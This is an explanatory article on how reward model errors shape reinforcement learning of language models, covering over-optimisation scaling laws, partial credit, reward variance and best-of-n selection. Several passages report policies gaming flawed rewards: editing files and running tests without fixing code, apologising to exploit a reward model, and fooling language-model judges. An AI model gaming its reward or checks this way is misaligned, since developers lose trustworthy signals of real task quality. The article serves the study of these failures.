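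Shang and colleagues prove a stronger version of this reversal. If the features are similar enough and the lists' lengths meet certain conditions, the policy reaches the best answer without a long stall when the mediocre answer is scored accurately. If the mediocre answer is scored too low, the policy may never reach the best answer, so the error becomes harmful instead of beneficial. By the same reasoning, a moderately high score for a worthless near-correct answer can be beneficial, because it also raises the probability of the correct answer.

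When the inner product is negative, raising the probability of the mediocre answer lowers the probability of the best answer. The stall then lasts even longer, and for some starting policies it never ends.

It is hard to say which case applies to real near-correct answers. The shared text suggests that their features are very similar, and Xie and colleagues found nearly identical representations for such pairs in reward models. But Shang and colleagues chose the features in their simulations by hand, so their simulations do not show how similar a language model's features are for solutions ending in 370 and 380.

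Similarity between the two answers also makes it harder to move the policy from the near-correct answer to the correct one. In the example with an inner product of 0.9, both answers gain probability, but the near-correct one still gains faster. Once the average reward rises above 0.8, the near-correct answer's advantage turns negative, and pushing its probability down also pushes down the correct answer's. A score that guides the policy to the right method may therefore be less useful for correcting the final digit.

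### Many prompts instead of one

The theory also assumes a single prompt, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all its prompts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studied wrong rewards across prompts using majority-vote rewards, which treat the policy's most common answer to a problem as correct. The majority was sometimes wrong, but this had little effect on the overall update because errors on different prompts pushed the parameters in different directions.

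For near-correct answers, this suggests that a recurring error is more dangerous than an isolated one. If a reward model overrates the answer 380 because of a quirk in one answer key, updates from other prompts may outweigh the effect. But when it overrates numbered layouts on thousands of prompts, those errors all push the policy toward numbered layouts.

The evidence is limited. The gradient measurements covered five models, but the training runs used only Qwen3-4B-Base. Over the nine measured steps, errors also accumulated slightly faster than they would have if their directions were random.

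### Errors on answers the policy rarely gives

Shang and colleagues also argue that wrong scores for unlikely answers are benign, since an answer's effect on training is proportional to its probability. Suppose that the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set of answers Z. Train one policy on each reward for a time T. The two policies stay within a total variation distance of ε, meaning that no set of answers differs in probability by more than ε, as long as the starting probability of Z is at most

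2ε / (Δ · exp(10 · B² · T)).

Here Δ is the largest scoring error and B is the length of the longest feature list. For B = 1, Δ = 2, T = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound covers only sets with a starting probability below about 2.3 in a million. This limit falls to about one in ten billion at T = 2 and to below 10^(−150) at T = 35, which is roughly how long the correct answer took to reach 90% in the worked example.

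Rare errors can be harmless well above the bound, so it is too strict to tell a developer which errors are safe to ignore. Suppose that one of the hundred wrong answers has a probability of only 0.0001 and a score of 1, the same as the correct answer. Its logit grows at a rate of about 0.00014, which is 1/200 of the correct answer's rate. Even if it were the only answer with a high score, it would need thousands of units of time to dominate the policy.

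The limit applies to the total probability of all the wrongly scored answers. Ten thousand differently worded solutions, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to 1%. If they share a flaw that the reward model misses, they probably have similar features, so rewarding one makes the others more likely. The one-sentence answer that took over in Tiwari and colleagues' training run was presumably also rare at the start.

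A low starting probability therefore does little to protect against a flaw that many answers share. It does even less when a long run or a weak KL penalty lets the policy move far from its starting distribution.

### Rewards for partly correct answers

The theory matters when developers choose how to reward tasks with several requirements. They can give partial credit for meeting some of them, or reward only answers that meet them all. Partial credit provides a signal when complete answers are rare. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) scores answers by the share of a checklist they satisfy. It notes that this can give two failed answers different rewards, but that it can also reward incomplete answers. If the policy meets one requirement much more often than the others, answers that meet only that one are the kind of common, mediocre answer on which it can stall.

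Shang and colleagues tested this by adding the same two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts and training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. In one pair, the first instruction was to begin the answer with a verb, and the second was to start each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The starting policy followed the verb instruction much more often than the alphabet instruction. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, while the binary reward gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

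With partial credit, the policy learned only to begin its answers with a verb. With the binary reward, it learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The binary reward can't reinforce a complete answer until the policy produces one by chance. Each run sampled about 1.5 million answers. If the initial chance of a complete answer were one in a million and stayed constant, about one run in five would never produce one.

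The two rewards worked about equally well when the policy started out following both instructions in a pair with similar probability. That pair asked for exactly 13 numbers and a new line for each word. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same difference between pairs with uneven starting probabilities and balanced pairs.

Uneven starting probabilities did not always cause a stall. On two other uneven pairs, Qwen3-1.7B learned both instructions quickly with partial credit. With the binary reward, it learned both instructions in one pair and failed on the other pair. The instructions may have been compatible enough for progress on one to help with the other, as with similar features. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and published those they considered representative, so the results do not show how often partial credit fails.

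*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that partial credit clearly helped on problems the starting model never solved. Training began with graded rewards and then switched to binary ones, and the policy went suddenly from failing these problems to mastering them. This fits the theory, since a policy that never gives a complete answer gets no signal from a binary reward, and the later switch removes the reward for stopping halfway.

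Partial credit also has to reward steps that lead to a correct answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a software-repair project in which the policy could earn points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a set of changes. These points gave it a signal where the binary reward had given none, but it learned to edit more files and run more tests without fixing anything. On the pencil problem, credit for computing 17 × 24 = 408 rewards a step that a correct solution needs, while credit for showing any calculation would also reward adding up the three numbers.

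### Harm-aware ranking accuracy

Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy that forgives an error when the overrated answer scores below the policy's average. For each test prompt, they sample ten answers from the policy and average their scores. The reward model passes the item if every worse answer scores below either the better answer or this average:

highest score of a worse answer < max(score of the better answer, policy's average score).

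In the earlier example with an average of −0.3, ranking 79 above 380 counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the harm-aware version, because both answers score below the average. With the weaker policy, whose average was −0.84, the same ranking counts as an error under both measures. Harm-aware accuracy therefore has to be calculated separately for each policy.

One experiment trained four small policies separately with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold score. For each policy, the experiment compared the reward models' ranking by accuracy with their ranking by how much training on them raised the gold score.

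Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, harm-aware and ordinary accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the harm-aware metric could add very little.

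One of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward, shows how much the metric misses. It ranked 82.8% of the test pairs correctly, but its effect on the gold score varied enormously:

| Policy | Change in gold score with internlm2 | Range for the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | +0.21 to +0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.24 to +0.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | +2.01 to +2.26 |
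| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | +0.35 to +0.46 |

One reward model was the best of the 13 for training OLMo and the worst for the other three policies. After training with it, the smaller Llama policy won only 0.9% of comparisons with its untrained version, according to a GPT judge. Yet the reward model's harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for that policy (85.0%) as for OLMo (85.4%). The test pairs evidently did not include the answers that ruined the Llama policy.

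Accuracy also does not reliably predict how well judge models that write out their reasoning will work in training. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of their verdicts predicted RLHF results only weakly, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that the most accurate judge did not always train the best policy.

### Reward variance

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still train the policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt. When variance is low, the policy's usual answers all get nearly the same score, so their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

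Near-correct answers can easily cause low variance in scores. Suppose that a policy answers 370 half the time and 380 the other half. If 60% of annotators agree on which answer is better, the fitted score gap is 0.41 and the variance is 0.04. If 95% agree, the gap is 2.94 and the variance is 2.16. A reward model with either gap ranks the pair correctly, but training initially corrects the error about seven times as fast with the larger gap.

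Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. This holds however accurate the reward model is. The result covers policies that generate text token by token, so it is more general than the stalling theorem, although it also assumes exact gradients.

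To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO, again using ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth ranked answers exactly as the gold model did, but the gaps between its scores were artificially compressed, so it was perfectly accurate with low variance. All rewards were on the same scale.

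| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. After the first pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, but the comparison covered only a few reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow.

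High variance only speeds up training towards whatever the proxy rewards. With longer training on imperfect reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in gold score, because it was too inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, because variance depends on which answers a policy tends to give.

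Reward variance at the start of training does not explain the beneficial errors that Shang and colleagues describe. In the worked example, scoring the near-correct answer, 380, at 0.8 gives a starting variance of 0.72, while scoring it at −1 gives 0.08, yet the policy reaches the correct answer sooner with the lower variance. The high starting variance comes mostly from the difference in score between 380 and the plainly wrong answers. As the policy learns to avoid those answers, the variance falls to about 0.03 by the time the probability of 380 reaches 99%.

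GRPO partly removes the effect of the score gap's size by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are 370 and half are 380, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 3 points or by 0.01. This speeds up learning when the reward model scores the correct answer slightly higher, but when it scores the near-correct one slightly higher, as with the Schrödinger's cat answers, the policy learns the mistake as fast as it would from a large gap.

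## Why errors among the highest-scored answers matter most under strong optimisation

The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β is an exponential tilt of the starting policy: it multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r / β), then rescales. For any two answers a and b, it gives

π(a) / π(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

A reward lead of 0.2 points multiplies the odds of one answer over another by 1.2 when β is 1, by 7.4 when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.02.

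Suppose a policy for the pencil problem starts out giving the correct answer, 370, with probability 10%, the near-correct answer, 380, with probability 30%, and plainly wrong answers with probability 60%. The proxy scores are 2.0, 2.2 and 0. If only 370 counts as good, the best policy for each penalty looks like this:

| β | KL from the start | Mean proxy reward | Correct (370) | Near-correct (380) | Plainly wrong |
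|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.86 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.84 | 18.3% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 2.18 | 10.9% | 89.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 2.19 | 4.3% | 95.7% | under 0.01% |

Accuracy peaks at 18.8%, when β is about 0.73. As β falls to that value, 370 and 380 both gain probability from the plainly wrong answers, which score at least two points lower. Once the plainly wrong answers are nearly gone, 380 can gain probability only by taking it from 370, and accuracy falls. This drop is hard to see in the training statistics. Between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1, accuracy falls by more than half, while the mean proxy reward rises by only 0.01 and the KL by only 0.09.

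A much larger error at the bottom of the scale does less damage. If the reward model gave the plainly wrong answers 1 instead of 0, accuracy at β = 1 would be 14.6% instead of 18.3%, but at β = 0.1 it would still be 4.3%. Swapping the scores of the answers 370 and 380 would raise accuracy at β = 0.1 from 4.3% to 71.1%.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in GPT-3-family language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues as the gold model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy with best-of-n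 selection or PPO and tracked the gold score.

They measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- best-of-n selection: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. (Gao and colleagues write them as α and β, but their β is not the penalty coefficient.) Under best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the score peaks at a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and the gain disappears at a KL of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

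The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be accurate very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger reward models had a smaller b under both methods. Under reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for every size, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline and raised the peak. More training data also helped, though a and b varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data for one pass gave a much higher gold score, but repeating the same data for four passes gave no improvement over one.

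Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" ran most of its PPO experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one worked like early stopping. The policy stopped at a smaller KL, but its gold score at any given KL was no better. The paper warns that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also needed a far larger KL than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised.

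Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce such a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data but no better beyond some greater length, a reward model that has learned to favour length will keep giving longer answers higher scores.

The gold model also limits what the experiment can reveal. If the gold model and the proxy both fail to detect the error in 380, a policy that moves from 370 to 380 will not lose any gold score.

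### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The expected lead of the best of m such answers over the average is at most σ√(2 log m), so more comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. With a KL budget K, the gain in true reward is at most

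σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score under best-of-n selection, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 80.3% for a line in √M. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were reversed at random. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.8 to 3.6, so collecting more data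 is a slow way to postpone the decline. The experiments used best-of-n selection and exponential tilts of a fixed pool of answers, and did not train a policy.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy straight from preference pairs. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), solves the exponential tilt for the reward, which gives

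r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt,

and puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

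With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Under weak penalties, the best result often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fitted these curves, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy barely predicted the win rate.

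Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers missing from the preference data. Suppose the policy starts out giving the answers 370 and 380 equally often, and annotators prefer each one half the time. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the two answers remain equally likely. This is true of a policy that gives each answer half the time, but also of one that puts almost all its probability on a third answer that no annotator has seen. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to unseen answers.

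### Best-of-n selection and the top percentile

In best-of-n selection, the share of the outcome that depends on the top of the scale follows directly from n. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank a policy's answers to a prompt by proxy score on a scale u from 0 to 1, and write Q(u) for the average true reward at rank u. The expected true reward of the selected answer is

∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1.

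The factor n · u^(n−1) is flat when n = 1 and concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. The selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores 8% of the time when n = 8, 47% when n = 64 and 99% when n = 512. A reward model that fails only within the top 1% can therefore look sound in a test with small n and fail when a developer raises n. Gui and colleagues also prove that the true reward can fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere.

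*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes one way that errors among the highest-scored answers can come to matter most when every answer is either right or wrong. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if the reward model's ranking accuracy, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, is more than half. With many samples, the outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

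Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed. Correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w. Accuracy then rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, n* is about 260. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.4 instead, n* falls to about 23. The formula is approximate and ignores how many of the answers are correct, so accuracy may start falling at a different n. Near-correct answers can lower n*, because the scores of wrong answers are widely spread when they include both a low score for 79 and a high score for 380.

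Such declines are uncommon in recent tests. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, no accuracy curve showed a statistically supported decline. When they received only the answers, accuracy on one benchmark with one reward model peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. When that reward model also received the question, accuracy peaked at n = 64.

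The same study examined 65 task and reward model combinations, using public pools of 32 answers per prompt. The few declines it found support for were all in code generation. This is reassuring for best-of-n selection with a modest n, but 32 answers per prompt are too few to show much about the top 1%, and training can move a policy much further than selecting from such a pool.

### The theorem in *Chasing the Tail*

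Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a corresponding result for the exponential tilt. They make three assumptions:

- The proxy reward is a function of the true reward, so two answers of equal quality always get the same score.
- Under the starting policy, the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer's reward is then its percentile, and the average reward equals the win rate against the starting policy.
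- The proxy reward has the same even spread. An error can therefore exchange the scores of good and bad answers, but cannot change how many answers get each score.

Under these assumptions, the KL of the best policy depends only on β, whatever the errors. If g(u) is the true reward of an answer with proxy score u, the win rate is

∫ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1)), from u = 0 to u = 1.

The factor e^(u/β) gives more weight to higher scores. Answers in the top tenth of proxy scores receive 15% of the weight at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. The theorem implies that an error near the top does more harm than the same error near the bottom, and that this gap widens as the penalty weakens. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly still gives nearly the best possible win rate at moderate KL.

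They also write that the win rate collapses when the proxy is inaccurate in the high-reward region. How far it falls depends on which answers the proxy places in that region. Suppose the proxy exactly reverses the order of the top fraction c and ranks everything else correctly. As β approaches zero, the policy settles on the answer with the highest proxy score, whose true reward is 1 − c. If c is 10%, the win rate peaks at about 92.5% and then falls only to 90%. The proxy would have to reverse the whole top half to bring the win rate back to its starting 50%.

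Far fewer errors can ruin the policy if they put bad answers at the top. The last column of this table assumes that the proxy exchanges the worst 1% of answers with the best 1%:

| β | KL | Win rate, correct proxy | Win rate, top 10% reversed | Win rate, worst 1% scored as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 80.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99.0% | 91.0% | 36.4% |
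| Approaching 0 | No limit | 100% | 90% | 1% |

The harm from overscoring a near-correct answer therefore depends on the answer's true value. An essay with one wrong date may belong in the top 10%, so scoring it above a flawless essay does little harm. The answer with the tenfold dosing error belongs at the bottom, so a reward model that scores it highest makes the error in the last column.

The assumptions fit tasks with right and wrong answers poorly. If the only true rewards are 0 and 1, they cannot be spread evenly. A proxy that gives two correct solutions different scores is also not a function of the true reward, even if it separates 370 from 380. The exponential weighting does not depend on these assumptions, since it comes from the tilt itself. The assumptions make the KL equal for every proxy, so errors can be compared at the same distance from the starting policy.

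### Rubrics refined on strong answers

Making a reward model more accurate on the best answers requires examples of excellent answers, which the starting policy rarely produces. Zhang and colleagues first took examples from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and trained an ordinary preference reward model on them. On medical questions, the resulting policy beat a stronger reference model in 22.4% of comparisons, versus 26.8% when the reward model learned from the starting policy's answers. Using both sources raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features of Gemini's writing.

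They then used the strong answers to write better rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong answers and added or revised criteria based on what distinguished them. In the most thorough version, it repeated this four times, each time with the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. In one medical example, two answers that correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye each scored 18 out of 20 under the initial rubric. The refined rubric also required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

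To test the rubrics, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to check each criterion. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. In the table, "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models. The accuracy columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The high-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the low-reward pairs from the base model.

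| Rubric | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, medical | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

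Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so rubrics can score below 50% accuracy without doing worse than guessing. Two strong answers often tie because they satisfy all the same criteria, and part of the improvement may come from breaking these ties.

Replacing a good pair with a great pair raised accuracy on high-reward pairs by 3.6 percentage points and lowered it on low-reward pairs by 1.2 points, yet win rates rose in all three domains. This result supports the theory especially well. The diverse set is harder to explain because it had the highest win rates, although its accuracy on high-reward pairs was 1.3 points below that of four great pairs. That gap could be chance, since the accuracy test used only 1,000 prompts.

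In longer training runs on medical and financial questions, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined only once, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Repeated refinement on diverse answers delayed this over-optimisation considerably but did not prevent it.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues modelled this setup on the gold-model experiments so that differences between writer and judge would not affect the comparison. However, GPT-4.1 could miss the same error in both roles. The benchmark scores offer a partial check. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones, and the score on PRBench, a finance benchmark, rose from 0.269 to 0.302.

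### Rare answers during training and at the optimum

Excellent answers and successful exploits may both be very improbable under the starting policy, and Shang and colleagues found that scoring errors on improbable answers are usually benign. Their result applies to a policy that follows the exact gradient for a limited time, with no KL penalty. The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* applies to the best policy for a given KL penalty, however long training takes to reach it.

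Suppose that the policy in the opening example can also give an exploit, a worthless answer with a proxy score of 3.0 and a starting probability of one in a million. At the optimum, the exploit's probability is still below 0.001% at β = 1 and is 0.9% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05 it is 97%. In general, a rare answer with starting probability q overtakes a common one with starting probability p when

β < (difference in score) / log(p / q).

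Against 380, which starts at 30% and scores 0.8 points less, the threshold is 0.063.

Training may take a very long time to reach the optimum. If the exploit shares no features with other answers, its logit initially grows by about two millionths per unit of time under the exact gradient. An algorithm that learns from samples would need about a million attempts on average to sample it once. Both results can therefore hold for the same answer. The error is harmless in a short run but determines the outcome if training gets close to the optimum under a weak penalty.

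Near-correct answers are often not rare. In the opening example, 380 starts out three times as common as 370 and has the highest score, so the policy shifts toward 380 early in training and still favours it at the optimum.

It is not clear how close real training runs come to the optimum. In their rubric experiments, Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.01 and used rewards between 0 and 1. At the optimum, scoring 0.1 higher than another answer would multiply an answer's relative odds by about 22,000. Their training made two passes through 5,000 prompts and probably stopped well short of that, so the theorem is more useful for identifying which errors become important than for predicting the results of a particular run.

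The highest-scoring answers also change as the policy learns. *CARE* (2026) extends the argument to rubrics that developers revise during training. A high reward multiplies an answer's odds at each step, so errors compound when they affect answers that repeatedly score at the top.

### Errors with heavy tails

The size of extreme errors also matters. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors.

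Suppose the chance that an answer's score contains an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and is otherwise unchanged, gains about 15 points of proxy reward at a KL of 0.15. A policy that gives answers with errors above one million in 0.001% of cases gains the same amount at a KL of 0.0003. The true reward hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the answers are unchanged. With even larger and rarer errors, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL approaches zero.

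Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in the scores of the two open reward models they examined. The scores of ordinary generated text looked approximately normal. An automated search found token sequences with high scores, but the starting policy was so unlikely to write them that using the best one in 1% of answers would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the reward by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer and more extreme scores. Bounded rewards, such as a verifier's 0 or 1 or a rubric score between 0 and 1, cannot have heavy tails.

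If the errors had no heavy tails and were independent of answer quality, the true reward would keep rising as the penalty weakened. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues measured happened because the errors depended on quality. Gui and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation. They show that normally distributed errors can make best-of-n selection worse than choosing at random if the errors vary most among the worst answers, because the highest scores then belong mostly to bad answers with large positive errors. In one of their simulations, the true reward eventually fell as n grew, even though the proxy's ranking accuracy was 82.8%.

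## What happened when policies were trained on flawed rewards

The clearest evidence of how flawed rewards affect training comes from runs that tracked both the proxy reward and a separate measure of quality. For arithmetic or code, a program can check the answers. Preference reward models mostly score answers that no program can check, so researchers use human raters or stronger judges instead, and the evidence is less exact.

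### Runs with preference reward models

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimisation, as judged by human ratings of answer quality, as typical of RLHF with PPO. The paper attributes it to distribution shift, as the policy's answers become less like those used to train the reward model. Its analysis shows that standard RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited training data.

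A single flaw in a reward model can be enough to make training fail. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept apologising to get those scores, and training collapsed. An apology fits into an answer to almost any prompt, so the policy could exploit the flaw throughout the training data.

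Outside judges have also recorded severe failures. After one of Shang and colleagues' runs, for example, the Llama policy almost always lost to its untrained version. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that over-optimisation recurs across alignment methods and model sizes. They write that without an explicit reward model, it tends to produce a narrow set of "safe" answers of little use.

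A judge that isn't used in training can still share the weaknesses of the one that is. Gupta and Joshi report that *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found such a case when policies were trained against language-model judges. The policies exploited judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning first. When the training judge reasoned first, the policy's answers also fooled the stronger gold judge, and the policy reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

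### An exact check on explanations

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task whose true reward a program can compute. The task concerns access rules, which allow or block an action such as an AI agent's use of a tool. Each decision depends on ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the target domain, which have 124,416 possible combinations. The policy has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. A program lists every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer settle it if any feature were removed.

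The true reward combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The reward is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Suppose three features determine a decision, and an explanation cites those three and five irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its true reward is about 0.55. A flawed verifier that checks only whether the cited features determine the decision gives this nearly correct explanation full reward.

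Before training, the researchers audited each verifier on faithful, partial, padded and wrong explanations they had constructed for 60 decisions. They measured selection error, the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting a tie as half an error. Selection error equals one minus ranking accuracy.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each verifier. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results, the two runs used different random seeds.

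| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
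| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |

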